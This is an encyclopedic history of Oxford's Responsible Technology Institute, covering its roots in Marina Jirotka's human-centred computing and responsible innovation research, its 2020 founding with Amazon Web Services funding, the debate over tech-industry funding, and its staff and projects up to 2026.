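# The Oxford Responsible Technology Institute: origins, founding and institutional history

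## What research at Oxford led to the institute?

The Responsible Technology Institute (RTI) is part of the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science. Its researchers study how to develop robots, artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computers and other digital technologies responsibly. Marina Jirotka, Professor of Human Centred Computing, directs the institute, which began in 2020 with seed money from an Amazon Web Services gift to the university.

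The RTI grew out of the department's Human Centred Computing (HCC) group, which studies how computing systems affect people and how to design them accordingly. Jirotka came to that subject from the narrower software engineering problem of finding out what a computer system has to do before anyone builds it.

### Watching people at work

Engineers call this task requirements engineering. Jirotka, who had studied social anthropology and psychology before retraining in computing, doubted that the obvious method, asking future users what they want, was enough. In *Professor Marina Jirotka, the accidental computer expert*, a profile for the university, Whitebloom quotes her reason: "People may not know what they want from a system." She preferred to watch what people did and work out their needs from that. Oxford hired her to do requirements engineering, and British Telecom (BT) supported her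 doctorate.

In one of her early studies, Jirotka and her colleagues filmed and observed traders at work in financial trading rooms. Their method borrowed from ethnography, in which anthropologists spend long periods among the people they study. BT was developing voice recognition to help traders record information more quickly. According to the University of Oxford's profile *Marina Jirotka*, the observations allowed the team to identify where the technology might succeed or fail.

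Heath, Jirotka and colleagues (1994), in *Unpacking collaboration*, studied share dealing at a securities house in the City of London and described how dealers interweave individual tasks with joint ones. A voice recogniser that treats a dealer's speech as dictation would have trouble there because the same words may also be for a colleague at the next desk, which an interview about the dealer's tasks could easily miss.

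In her doctoral thesis, *An investigation into contextual approaches to requirements capture*, Jirotka (2001) turned the trading-room work into a more general method. She drew on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that examines how people organise their activity from moment to moment. She then explored ways to model what she had observed, including formal notations that computer scientists use to describe processes that communicate with one another. A designer could use such a model to look for conflicts that a technical choice would introduce into the work.

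From 2003 Jirotka worked on computing for scientific and medical research. Her St Cross College, Oxford, biography, *Professor Marina Jirotka*, lists projects on trust in clinical practice and copyright in shared medical databases, and later ones on legal and regulatory issues of the next generation of the internet. These systems affect more people than those who operate them. Patients whose records are in a database may never see the software, so a researcher would learn less about them by watching it in use than about dealers by sitting in a dealing room.

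The group also broadened its description of its work. An older biography on The Conversation describes the group as studying how technology affects communication, collaboration and the exchange of knowledge in scientific, work and home settings. The University of Oxford's *Human Centred Computing* page now describes the group's subject as the effects of computing on "individuals, communities and societies", and lists responsible innovation among its main topics.

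### Responsible innovation and the FRRIICT interviews

Responsible innovation (RI), or responsible research and innovation (RRI), is the practice of anticipating and discussing a technology's social effects during its development, and changing the work in response. It took shape in debates about nanotechnology in the early 2000s and spread to geoengineering and synthetic biology before it reached computing. Its advocates often start from the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but cannot reliably predict its social consequences. By the time these are clear, the technology is widely used and hard to change.

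Jirotka brought the idea into computing through the Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (FRRIICT), where ICT means information and communications technology. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public funder, paid for the project, which ran from September 2011 to August 2014. Jirotka led it, with Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University in Leicester as co-investigator. When the project began, Jirotka promised in the University of Oxford's *Researching Responsible Innovation in ICT* to produce "the first comprehensive summary" of ethical challenges across the ICT community.

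The project centred on interviews. *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Eden, Jirotka and Stahl, 2013) counts 67: 48 with academics in computer science and related fields, 11 with people at funding bodies, and the rest with companies, charities and professional organisations. In an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues give a slightly different figure of 45 ICT researchers, plus representatives of other groups. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the team coded the transcripts for recurring themes. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017), another article from the project, dates the investigations as a whole to 2011–2013.

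Researchers and funders agreed that ICT research serves the public good. But funders asked applicants to describe only the good their work might do, and some interviewees feared they would not get the grant if they included possible harms in a proposal. Many also considered themselves responsible already because they obtained consent, protected data and kept their laboratories safe. Those duties don't cover the effects a project's results might have once other people use them.

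Eden and colleagues found that researchers often judged their responsibility by whether their work was "fundamental" or "applied". One roboticist, describing a robot that could throw a ball six metres where earlier versions had managed one, said his team's concern was performance, not how others used it. But most interviewees in computer science departments described their projects as a mixture of fundamental and applied work. Defending research as "fundamental" also leaves the social questions to whoever designs the final application, after other people have made the important decisions.

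The interviewees had plenty of ethical worries, however, including surveillance, the loss of jobs to machines, and whether patients should be able to switch off a robot that assists them. Towards the end of many interviews, some acknowledged that nobody had ever asked them to consider such questions.

Eden and colleagues chose breadth over depth, and they report what "many" or "most" interviewees thought without giving counts. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how common each argument is. The team's proposed remedy came from Jirotka's old field, requirements engineering. Requirements engineers already ran workshops and wrote scenarios with users, so they could use the same techniques to examine the purposes and possible misuse of research. Eden and colleagues suggested presenting this to engineers as a "problem space" instead of a matter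 of responsibility, since engineers are used to solving problems and might be less likely to see it as a constraint.

### The AREA framework and the four Ps

EPSRC already promoted a four-part guide to responsible innovation, the AREA framework, under which researchers should anticipate the possible outcomes of their work, reflect on its motives and methods, engage with the people it may affect, and act on what they learn. People in ICT told the FRRIICT team they wanted more detailed guidance, so the team extended the framework with four headings: process, product, purpose and people.

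In *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues trace each heading to a concern from the interviews. "Process" reflects speed, because a developer can release software and see it spread widely the same day, with little oversight. "Product" reflects the difficulty of predicting how people will use something as adaptable as software. "People" comes from what the ethicist Deborah Johnson calls the problem of many hands, in which so many individuals contribute to a system that nobody can easily say who is accountable for its effects. "Purpose" covers how boundaries blur as technologies merge.

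The four AREA steps and the four headings make a grid of sixteen cells, each with its own questions. A condensed version follows.

| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anticipate** | Is the planned method acceptable? | Will the product be socially desirable and sustainable? | Why do this research? | Have we included the right stakeholders? |
| **Reflect** | How will we examine our own process? | What uses, misuses and blind spots might there be? | Is the research controversial? | Who benefits, who is in control, and who takes responsibility for failures? |
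| **Engage** | How can a wide group take part? | What do those people think of the product? | Is the research agenda acceptable to them? | Who sets the priorities, and for whom? |
| **Act** | How can the project stay flexible? | What would make the product socially desirable? | How do we make sure the future it implies is desirable? | Who matters, and what training do we need? |

Stahl and colleagues open their article with a case that fits the cell for reflecting on people. A software engineer is helping to build a robot that will let frail older people stay in their own homes for longer. Relatives and professional carers can control some of its actions remotely. The engineer knows how to handle the robot's physical safety but worries about older people's independence.

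The fuller prompts for that cell, in ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT*, cover who is affected, who benefits, who is in control, who will take responsibility if things go wrong, and how the team could do things differently. The article leaves the answers to the engineer. A team might begin by noting that the robot affects the older person, the family, the paid carers and anyone who visits. A daughter may gain peace of mind from a remote connection that her father experiences as an intrusion. If he tells the robot to stop while she is telling it to move, someone on the team has to have decided whose command the software follows. If the robot then knocks him over, investigators will need to know who was directing it. One alternative would be to let him accept or refuse each remote session, which would turn a vague unease about independence into a design requirement,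 much as observations of traders had become requirements for trading systems.

The grid's headings are looser than its layout suggests. The 2017 article links software's adaptability to "product" and its pervasiveness to "purpose", while the ORBIT version reverses them. This matters little if the grid is a prompt for discussion, as its designers present it. Jirotka and colleagues write that it is "not a panacea" and cannot settle conflicts between opposing interests. They give reasons to think the grid could help, but they do not report a trial of whether teams that use it build better systems.

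### From one project to a programme

While FRRIICT was still running, the group joined two projects under the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme. The first, Governance for Responsible Innovation (GREAT), examined how responsible innovation works in practice and how policymakers could build it into research. The University of Oxford's *Governance for Responsible Innovation* page dates it from February 2013 to September 2015. The second, RESPONSIBILITY, set up an online forum and an observatory where researchers, policymakers and others could share work on the subject. It ran from February 2013 to January 2016, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Global Model and Observatory for International Responsible Research and Innovation Coordination*.

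The University of Oxford's *Responsible Research and Innovation* page, which the group wrote, lists GREAT and RESPONSIBILITY among the projects the group has "led and undertaken". The group's role looks smaller in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. It lists a coordinator in Namur, Belgium, for GREAT, and a coordinator in Munich and twelve other participants, one of them in Oxford, for RESPONSIBILITY. The group did lead the responsible innovation part of a third EU project, SmartSociety, where Jirotka's interests included a social charter for new digital platforms.

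It had the same role in Networked Quantum Information Technologies (NQIT), an EPSRC-funded research hub and the largest of four in the UK's £270 million national quantum technology programme. Quantum computing was difficult for the group because its methods began with observation, and hardly anyone yet used a quantum computer at work. With no equivalent of the trading room to observe, the group had to rely more on anticipation.

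Other projects dealt with technologies already in daily use. Digital Wildfire studied the rapid spread of harmful content on social media. Its researchers ran youth panels and competitions on bias in algorithms, good digital citizenship and staying safe online, and Jirotka gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI as part of the project. UnBias examined bias in the algorithms behind online services, and ReEnTrust examined users' trust in those algorithms. The group also developed the Ethical Hackathon, an event where people from different disciplines work together on an ethical issue as a practical problem. St Cross College traces the format to FRRIICT, and the group later extended it to work in Africa.

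FRRIICT's most direct successor was ORBIT, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT. According to the University of Oxford's *ORBIT* page, it began on 24 January 2017, led by Oxford and De Montfort, with EPSRC funding the launch phase. The plan was for a national centre to train and advise ICT researchers using the AREA framework and the four Ps. In 2020 its organisers set up a not-for-profit company so that the work could continue after the five-year grant ended. ORBIT says that the company's members are the two universities and three directors, and that it reinvests any surplus from training and consultancy in free materials.

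### What the group had by early 2020

By early 2020 the group had a way of studying people and technology together, a framework that ORBIT was teaching to other researchers, and an undergraduate course on ethics and responsible innovation in its department. De Montfort had been a partner since 2011. EPSRC had awarded Jirotka a five-year fellowship, RoboTIPS, to develop an "ethical black box", a recorder that would help investigators reconstruct accidents involving robots.

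Most of this work was funded by grants with end dates, each covering a particular technology or task. University pages from the period list researchers under individual projects, so it is hard to tell how many permanent staff the group had. An institute could give these researchers a shared base between grants and let them apply lessons from robotics to quantum computing without waiting for a funder to request the comparison. Jirotka's departmental profile, the University of Oxford's *Marina Jirotka*, similarly describes the new RTI as an "international and interdisciplinary hub" covering robotics, AI and the digital economy. Training was a weaker reason to create an institute, since ORBIT already provided it.

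## When was the institute founded, who paid for it, and what was it meant to do?

The money for a shared base came in 2020 from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. On 1 May, Oxford announced that AWS had given £7 million to the university's Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division, which includes the Department of Computer Science. In the announcement, *Oxford University and Amazon Web Services create a test-bed for cloud-based research* (University of Oxford, 2020), Jirotka said her team would expand its work on the ethical black box and "lay the foundations for an Institute of Responsible Technology". The institute was still a plan and did not yet have its present name.

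### Dating the start

The department's project page, *Responsible Technology Institute*, gives a start date of 1 September 2020. This is the best date to cite for the founding, although Oxford announced the plan and its funding on 1 May. However, the department lists the RTI as it lists its research projects, so 1 September may be when a budget started rather than when work began.

Searches found no launch event for the Responsible Technology Institute. The oldest posts on its news list, from 17 and 23 March 2021, are about a journal's special issue and the use of technology against Covid-19. Oxford's separate Institute for Ethics in AI, part of the Philosophy Faculty, had opened a month earlier with a panel discussion, according to the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI*.

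The RTI seems to have become public more gradually. A speaker's biography in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Seminar* describes Helena Webb, a senior researcher in computer science, as the research lead of the "newly formed" RTI. The seminar recording went online on 12 July 2021 (University of Oxford, *Ethics in AI Seminar*, 2021), so the description dates from then or earlier.

On 28 April 2022 the RTI published an animated video to introduce itself to the public, in a post titled *Launch of new animation for RTI*. The post is easy to mistake for an announcement of the institute's own launch, which had taken place about twenty months earlier.

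### What the AWS gift paid for

The gift supported a much wider programme than the RTI. A University of Oxford article from late 2021 names eight projects in the departments of Engineering Science and Computer Science. Six deal with robots and other autonomous systems: service robots that run on their own for long periods, automated logistics, control shared between people and robots, the emergency services, workplaces where people and robots work together, and intelligent machines more generally. The other two are the RTI and Responsible Robotics International.

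The Oxford Robotics Institute, which is in Engineering Science, received funding for three projects, according to its *Human-Machine Collaboration Programme*. The programme also funded 30 smaller "testbeds", due to run until 31 May 2022, on subjects from robots in space to education. Another part of the gift funded "Lighthouse" scholarships for 25 doctoral students between 2020 and 2022.

The two projects with "responsible" in their names may have overlapped. The *Publications and useful links* section of the website for RoboTIPS, Jirotka's ethical black box project, mentions a sister project within the RTI called "RoboTIPS International". That could be Responsible Robotics International under another name, but no source confirms it.

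The RTI's share of the £7 million appears to be unpublished. An equal split among the eight projects would give each £875,000, but that is probably too high because the gift also had to cover the scholarships. There is also no reason to think the money was split equally, since some projects had to build and run robots.

The announcement shows that AWS had a commercial interest in the programme. Max Peterson, an AWS vice-president, said that the donation would help new researchers use "cloud-native tools". In its notes to the announcement, Oxford said it hoped that graduates would think "cloud first" when they start companies. AWS therefore had a reason to want Oxford's researchers on its servers, but this does not show that it wanted anything from an institute on responsibility. Only Jirotka mentions the planned institute in Oxford's announcement. Amazon's announcement says that human-centred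 computing examines the effects of computing on people, but does not mention the institute.

### The mission

The Responsible Technology Institute's mission statement has five points:

- Bring together research that matters to universities, policymakers and companies.
- Collaborate with Oxford's computer scientists, the ORI and wider networks.
- Work with other organisations as a hub where different disciplines can meet on responsible technology.
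- Advise policymakers and government.
- Encourage public discussion of responsible innovation.

The RTI also offers guidelines, suggests directions for research and acts as a consultant to "sister organisations". Through this work, it hopes to reach the people who will develop future businesses, technologies and laws. Most of the mission is about connecting people who already work on the subject. It does not commit the RTI to a particular technology or set a target by which outsiders could measure success.

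The statement promises "culturally nuanced approaches to responsibility" without defining them. The closest thing to an explanation is the Responsible Technology Institute's *Colonialism and Computer Science*, a page written largely in the voice of the whole department. It acknowledges that critics have described computer science as a colonial system that exports technology designed for one society to others "without regard to local needs or contexts". It also argues that machine learning datasets reproduce hierarchies from the colonial past.

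The page's main example is a hackathon with the Harare Institute of Technology in Zimbabwe. Science teachers in southern Africa often lack laboratory equipment, so students at the event designed low-cost versions that others could easily copy. The students knew what local schools taught and which materials people could get. An equally cheap design from an engineer in Oxford might have depended on a part nobody in Harare could replace. The page also describes conservation projects in which local researchers direct the work on low-cost devices for tracking wildlife.

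On this reading, a culturally nuanced approach lets the people who will live with a technology help decide what counts as responsible design. This is easiest when everyone agrees on the goal, as they did with laboratory equipment. The page does not cover what researchers should do when local wishes conflict with their own ethical commitments, for example on privacy or the treatment of women.

The mission statement also refers to "gaps that exist in industry-related approaches to responsible technology", again without listing them. The group's earlier work suggests one, since the group had developed responsible innovation mainly with academics and the public bodies that fund them. A research council can make responsible innovation a condition of a grant, but it cannot require it of a company that pays for its own development. Jirotka said in May 2020 that she looked forward to extending the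 work "into industry", and the Responsible Technology Institute's news page later announced joint research with two consultancies, Capgemini in June 2022 and EY in January 2023.

The RTI was less sure that it could support researchers abroad. According to the department's page, it would be able to support researchers at institutions in other countries "if sufficient resources were available". The RTI's own website instead has "It hopes to support researchers", which doesn't make clear that the obstacle was money. Neither version describes a fund to which a researcher abroad could apply.

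The RTI also planned to apply responsible innovation to itself. In a sustainability statement written during the Covid-19 pandemic, it undertook to measure its carbon footprint, reuse existing computers and keep travel to a minimum. Members of the team had already organised what they call Oxford's first carbon-neutral conference, in 2019, and they considered offsetting much less desirable than avoiding emissions. The statement mostly describes plans and contains no measurements. The RTI was still looking for a partner to assess its footprint.

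### The 2020 editorial and the journal

Jirotka set out her idea of responsible technology more fully in the first editorial of the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, which appeared online on 1 July 2020, after the gift was announced but before the RTI's start date. She wrote it with Bernd Stahl, her partner on FRRIICT and the journal's other editor-in-chief. The editorial does not mention the planned institute.

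In *The Need for Responsible Technology*, Jirotka and Stahl (2020) start from the ancient Greek view that the point of ethics is to help people flourish, and ask how technology can contribute. By "responsible technology" they mean technology that people conceive, design and use in ways that promote human happiness. They do not mean machines that bear responsibility themselves, a question they call marginal because no existing system comes close to being able to. They see responsibility as a network of relationships in which new obligations join existing ones. This view fits the problem of many hands that the FRRIICT team had described.

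Jirotka and Stahl gave as examples Edward Snowden's disclosures about state surveillance and Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in politics. The British government had also just dropped its own Covid-19 contact-tracing technology in favour of one from large internet companies. Jirotka and Stahl expected people to contest that decision but did not take a side. They wanted the journal to presume no particular ethical or political position, and invited authors to ask who drives a technology's agenda and which interests are traded off.

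The journal grew out of an earlier one that its two editors had started at ORBIT, a training body for responsible innovation. The commercial publisher Elsevier published *The need for responsible technology* "on behalf of ORBIT", so the journal began as ORBIT's rather than the RTI's, although the RTI now has a page about it on its website. Klein College of Media and Communication (2020), part of Temple University, reported that 29 scholars had joined the first editorial board and that the first issue was due in October. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Journal of Responsible Technology*, the journal uses double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities, and is particularly interested in research with practical applications.

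ORBIT's journal had been free for both readers and authors. Its successor at Elsevier remained free to read, but authors would have to pay a publishing charge, with waivers for some, including researchers in eligible poorer countries. Jirotka and Stahl admitted that this was contentious among advocates of responsible innovation, who generally favour open science. They chose Elsevier because a small team had struggled to keep up with peer review, and they judged that the publisher's resources outweighed the disadvantages.

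### Can a technology company fund research on responsibility?

The AWS gift involved a similar exchange of resources for a commercial tie, and it came as criticism of such ties was growing. One of the best-known critiques, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), appeared the same year and compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It lists Amazon as a "Big Tech" company but does not discuss the RTI.

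In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, American tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with those protecting public health. They then set up a body to fund independent scientists. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. The jury in a 1990 Mississippi court case saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the money. The grants steered researchers towards other questions and made the companies look responsible, so the industry could benefit without anyone falsifying a result.

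Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' money can have the same effects, and can also give the companies a say in university decisions and help them find sympathetic academics. Their argument rests on incentives. A researcher who needs a grant has reason to choose questions that the funder will like, and may do so without noticing. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intend these effects, and say they cannot prove it.

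Abdalla and Abdalla support this with a count of computer science faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company at some point. The figure rose to 32 of 33 when past jobs and support for graduate study were included. There was too little information to classify another 16 ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were no more likely than AI faculty in general to have received direct funding, since the paper's tables give 48 of 83 (also 58%) for the wider group. These counts show how common the ties are but don't measure their effect on research.

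Their remedy would rule out an arrangement like the RTI's. They accept company funding for research on many technical problems, but argue that anyone who studies a company's effects on society should be financially independent of it, so they suggest separating AI ethics research from computer science departments. The RTI is in a computer science department, and its seed money came from the same gift as the robotics projects.

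Such a strict rule has two difficulties. First, companies keep their systems secret, so critical researchers may need their cooperation. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge this problem and would prefer laws that force companies to give access. Second, public funding also creates pressures, although a research council does not usually sell the product under study. Some FRRIICT interviewees, for example, reported being afraid to mention harms.

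No source shows that AWS influenced the RTI's choice of topics, its appointments or its findings. The University of Oxford reserves the right, in its donor charter, to choose who fills donor-supported academic posts and to approve student awards. This would stop a donor from picking the staff, but it does not address the subtler pressure that worries Abdalla and Abdalla. The charter is also a general policy and does not include the terms Oxford and AWS agreed.

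The RTI discloses the AWS gift on its website and says that it is now "primarily supported" by grants from public bodies, including EPSRC and the Economic and Social Research Council, along with "other industry support". If so, it depends far less on AWS than it did at the start. But the statement gives no amounts and does not name the companies that provide the industry support. AWS, IBM and Microsoft all appear in the RTI's list of collaborators, which does not distinguish those that give money from those that contribute data, equipment or advice. Abdalla and Abdalla recommend that every researcher publish complete funding information online, which for the RTI would mean adding the amounts and the companies' names.

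## Where does the institute sit in the university, and who works there?

The Responsible Technology Institute (RTI) describes itself as "an umbrella organisation for several research projects" that share a concern for technology's effects on society. Its current grants pay for particular projects, so the institute consists mostly of those projects and the people who work on them.

### What "institute" means here

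Other universities run some of the RTI's projects. Lancaster led one on the carbon footprint of digital technology and Nottingham led one on adolescent mental health, with Jirotka and her colleagues contributing part of the work. Even RoboTIPS is funded by Jirotka's personal fellowship. A project seems to count as the RTI's because its researchers belong to the RTI, whoever holds the grant.

The department also treats the RTI as a project. The University of Oxford lists the RTI as one of about two dozen projects in the HCC theme. RoboTIPS and several other projects that the RTI claims as its own have separate entries at the same level. The theme is broader than the RTI, since the list also includes work on children's anonymity online and on the design of the web that the RTI does not claim. But the two share people, and some doctoral students describe themselves as members of both. The RTI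 also names the Department of Computer Science as one of its academic partners, alongside universities such as Cambridge and Tokyo, although the RTI is part of that department.

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, has more staff of its own than the RTI. Its *Institute team* page for August 2026 lists its own professors, six postdoctoral fellows and nine professional staff, whereas the RTI has one project manager. Keri Grieman, a lawyer who works on AI regulation, and Varad Vishwarupe, a doctoral student, appear on both institutes' lists.

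### The tie to the Oxford Robotics Institute

The RTI's main partner in the university is the ORI, with which it has shared students and premises. In 2021 they jointly offered a doctoral studentship in psychological safety, which the RTI's *Funded Doctoral Studentship* notice describes as fully funded. In August 2022 the RTI asked for volunteers to try an autonomous driving simulation in an ORI building. Ben Hardin, one of the RTI's current doctoral students, studies how a self-driving car's interface could adapt to a passenger's state of mind and explain what the car is doing. His topic is close to that of the 2021 studentship, though no source says he held it.

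Lars Kunze, the RTI's technical lead, has been the most visible link between the two institutes. He works on AI that lets robots understand their surroundings and explain their behaviour in terms people can follow. This suits the RTI's interest in accidents, because an investigator can learn more from a robot that can explain why it stopped than from one that has only stored its sensor readings.

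Kunze no longer has his main job at Oxford. The Responsible Technology Institute still described him in November 2026 as a departmental lecturer at the ORI, but UWE Bristol's *Professor Lars Kunze* lists him as a professor there, specialising in the safety of robots and autonomous systems, and says he co-directs the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Lars Kunze* confirms the move and lists him as a visiting fellow who still leads its Cognitive Robotics Group. The UWE and ORI pages both call him the RTI's technical lead, so he has probably kept that role. The RTI's link with the ORI now depends partly on someone who works mainly in Bristol, where the robotics laboratory was already an RTI partner.

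### Did the RTI end in September 2025?

The University of Oxford project page that gives the RTI's start date also gives an end date of 30 September 2025. Taken literally, these dates would make the RTI a project that lasted five years and one month and is now over.

However, the RTI gained a second director a few weeks after the end date. Binns (2025) announced on the social network Bluesky on 24 October that he was joining as co-director, and invited people to get in touch about working together. The department also announced the appointment. The University of Oxford's *Reuben Binns appointed Co-Director of the Responsible Technology Institute* describes the RTI in the present tense and says that Binns will help further its mission. The saved copy of that announcement has no date, so Binns's post is the best evidence of when he took up the role.

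The RTI also continued to publish news. On 17 November 2025 it posted a report on a conference about young people's digital lives, and on 5 May 2026 it advertised a workshop on responsible quantum computing at IEEE Quantum Week, a professional conference. The workshop was still the top news item on the institute's home page in November 2026.

Most likely, a funding period or a departmental listing ended in September 2025 and the institute carried on. The HCC project list offers some support for this. It has two alphabetical groups, the first with three projects and the second with all the others, including FRRIICT, which ended in 2014, and the RTI. The second group looks like a list of finished projects, but the department may simply move an entry there once its end date has passed.

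The RTI's departmental listing ended in September 2025, but the institute was still active in 2026. Neither Oxford nor the RTI has explained the date. It could mark the end of the AWS seed money, but this is an inference, since no source connects the two.

### The directors and leads

Jirotka has directed the RTI from the start. She already had experience of running research across departments and universities. According to the University of Oxford, she became associate director of the Oxford e-Research Centre in 2006 and deputy director of a national programme on computing in social science in 2009. She has also advised a House of Lords committee on an inquiry into children and the internet. She co-directs ORBIT and co-edits the *Journal of Responsible Technology*. Two more of the RTI's five staff have roles on the journal, Kunze as an editor and Carolyn Ten Holter as a member of the editorial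 board.

Binns, an associate professor in the department, works across computer science, law and philosophy. He came to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015. From 2018 to 2020 he was also a research fellow at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, advising on how the law applies to AI. More recently he published a study of how Uber's constantly changing prices affect its drivers and passengers.

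His experience is useful to the institute because it wants to extend responsible innovation to companies, over which research councils have little influence. A data protection regulator can investigate and fine a company without its agreement.

Binns may also have a more political idea of the field than Jirotka does. In September 2025, shortly before he joined the RTI, he wrote on Bluesky that "human centered" originally described a movement of workers who wanted to take over the production of technology and direct it "towards socially useful technologies". He cited the Lucas Plan, a 1976 proposal by employees of the British manufacturer Lucas Aerospace to make such products instead of weapons. Jirotka and Stahl, by contrast, wanted their journal to be politically neutral. But Binns was writing in a personal capacity, and a social media post is weak evidence of where he might take the institute.

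Ten Holter, the policy lead, has degrees in law, in librarianship and information science, and in marketing communications. She wrote her doctoral thesis on the responsible development of quantum computing and was later seconded to the Office for Quantum, part of the government's science department. She also worked with the British Army on a separate fellowship. Her biography lists eight research projects, on subjects including quantum computing, driverless cars and young people's mental health.

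The fifth member of staff, Fabiano Carnelos, manages projects, helps write funding proposals and looks for international partners. His background is in economics and finance. Apart from the two directors, he is the only person listed whose main work is running the RTI.

Two important early members of staff have left. One is Helena Webb, the RTI's early research lead, a social scientist who studies how people use technology. The Institute for Ethics in AI says she also helped run the department's student courses on computers in society and on ethics and responsible innovation. She moved to the University of Nottingham in August 2021, according to the university's page *Helena Webb*. That was within a year of the RTI's official start date, and nobody on the 2026 staff list has the title of research lead.

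Pericle Salvini arrived as Webb was leaving. According to a profile on the RoboTIPS website that matches his biography, he joined the project in summer 2021. He had managed RoboLaw, a 2012–2014 EU project on the legal and ethical questions that robots raise, so he knew the law an accident investigator would need. He also led the RTI's project with a south London library on involving local people in decisions about AI. The RTI now lists him as an academic visitor.

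### Fewer staff, more visitors

Salvini's change of title is part of a wider pattern. The RTI's staff page listed 19 people in April 2025 and 22 in November 2026, but fewer of those listed in 2026 were staff.

| | April 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 | 5 |
| Doctoral students | 7 | 6 |
| Visitors | 0 | 9 |
| Associate members | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **19** | **22** |

Three of the RTI's eight staff in April 2025 were research associates, but by November 2026 it had none. Research associates usually work on a particular grant and leave when it ends, so they may have left because their projects finished. Kunze is now in Bristol and Carnelos has a management job, which leaves Jirotka, Binns and Ten Holter as the only research staff who work mainly at Oxford.

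The growth in visitors is harder to interpret. In April 2025 the staff page had no separate category for them, but the RTI's research page mentioned "visiting research fellows" around that time, so some visitors may have been unlisted or listed under another heading. At least two of the nine, Salvini and Grieman, are former RoboTIPS researchers whom the RTI has kept on its list.

Most of the visitors work or study elsewhere. George Chalhoub is an assistant professor at University College London who studies how people understand privacy and security risks. Blaise Cooper is an army officer who studies how information spreads online. Vincent Bryce, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the business case for responsible innovation, works full-time in change management. Omer Gunes runs a company that grew out of his Oxford doctorate. He launched two Amazon-funded projects in the department with Jirotka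 and another professor, a tie to Amazon separate from the 2020 gift. It is unclear how much time the visitors give to the RTI.

The two associate members are closer to the RTI's current research. Mira Wolf-Bauwens leads work on responsible quantum computing at IBM, which builds quantum computers, and Natasha Oughton leads on policy and ethics at the UK's National Quantum Computing Centre. They ran a workshop together with Ten Holter at IEEE Quantum Week in 2024.

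Among the students, Jumana Baghabrah studies whether people in different cultures accept social robots, and Sumaya Nur Adan studies the security of decentralised AI systems. Sydney Reis uses ethnography to find out how technology workers make sense of the international effects of what they build. Jirotka once observed traders in a similar way, but Reis is observing the people who make the technology. She is also developing a software tool to encourage designers to think about those effects. At least some of the students have funding from outside the RTI. Vishwarupe, for example, has a scholarship from the Institute for Ethics in AI.

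These lists are only a rough guide to who was at the RTI on a given day. Another copy of the staff page, online in the same month, lists 23 people. The extra person is Brittany O'Duffy, a doctoral student who studies how AI affects young people's sense of identity. Both copies include two visitors, Jasmin Stein and Gina-Maria Pöhlmann, whose entries are for Hilary term 2026 (January to March). Grieman is listed under "Academic Visitor", but her biography still calls her a research associate on RoboTIPS. Errors of this size are too small to explain the fall in staff, but they make a difference of one student meaningless.

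### The student network and the advisory board

The RTI's student network is also open to people outside Oxford. The RTI announced it in *RTI Student Network* (2020) on 9 December 2020, three months before the oldest posts on the institute's news list. The notice invited graduate students from any country or discipline to join monthly reading groups and present unfinished research to one another. One of its two contacts, Tyler Reinmund, listed an address at University College London, while the other, Lize Alberts, was at Oxford. According to the RTI's *Student Network* page, the network is student-led and its reading groups cover philosophy, law, economics and the health sciences as well as AI.

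The institute's best-documented event was a panel held on Zoom on 22 September 2021. According to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Responsibility in Industry* notice, Jirotka chaired the discussion, which was about what responsibility should mean for businesses. The speakers included Jack Stilgoe, a University College London academic who studies the governance of new technologies, and a human rights specialist from the consultancy BSR. Others came from the accountancy firm PwC and from AWS, so students heard about corporate responsibility partly from an employee of the institute's donor.

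In October 2022 the network hosted an online talk by Upol Ehsan of the Georgia Institute of Technology about the harm algorithms cause. Searches found no later event. The network's page still lists Reinmund and Alberts as contacts, but neither is on the November 2026 staff page, so the network may have stopped meeting.

Even less is public about the advisory board. The RTI's website menu lists one, but searches found neither its page nor any members' names. The Institute for Ethics in AI, by contrast, has named the members of its advisory council and says that the council meets twice a year. A list of the RTI board's members would show whether any of them work for the companies the RTI collaborates with.

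## How did its projects change between 2020 and 2026?

The RTI started with RoboTIPS, Jirotka's fellowship on accidents involving robots, which had begun eighteen months before the institute's official start date. It then took on projects on self-driving vehicles, carbon emissions, young people's mental health and the use of AI in companies, and continued the group's earlier work on quantum computing.

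| Project and subject | Dates | Funder | Lead | RTI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTIPS: robot accidents | March 2019 – February 2024 | EPSRC | Oxford | Led, with UWE Bristol |
| RoAD: data from self-driving vehicles | April 2021 – March 2022 | Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub | Oxford | Led |
| PARIS-DE: carbon footprint of digital technology | Announced 2021 | EPSRC | Lancaster | Co-led the work on impact |
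| AMHDM: adolescent mental health | Announced 2021 | Medical Research Council | Nottingham | Supported responsible innovation |
| NQIT impact study: quantum computing | Around 2021 | University of Oxford | Oxford | Led |
| RAILS: autonomous systems that change | January 2022 – June 2024 | TAS Hub | Oxford | Led |
| Community lab: public discussion of AI | October 2022 – January 2024 | Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund | Oxford | Led, with a library and ORBIT |
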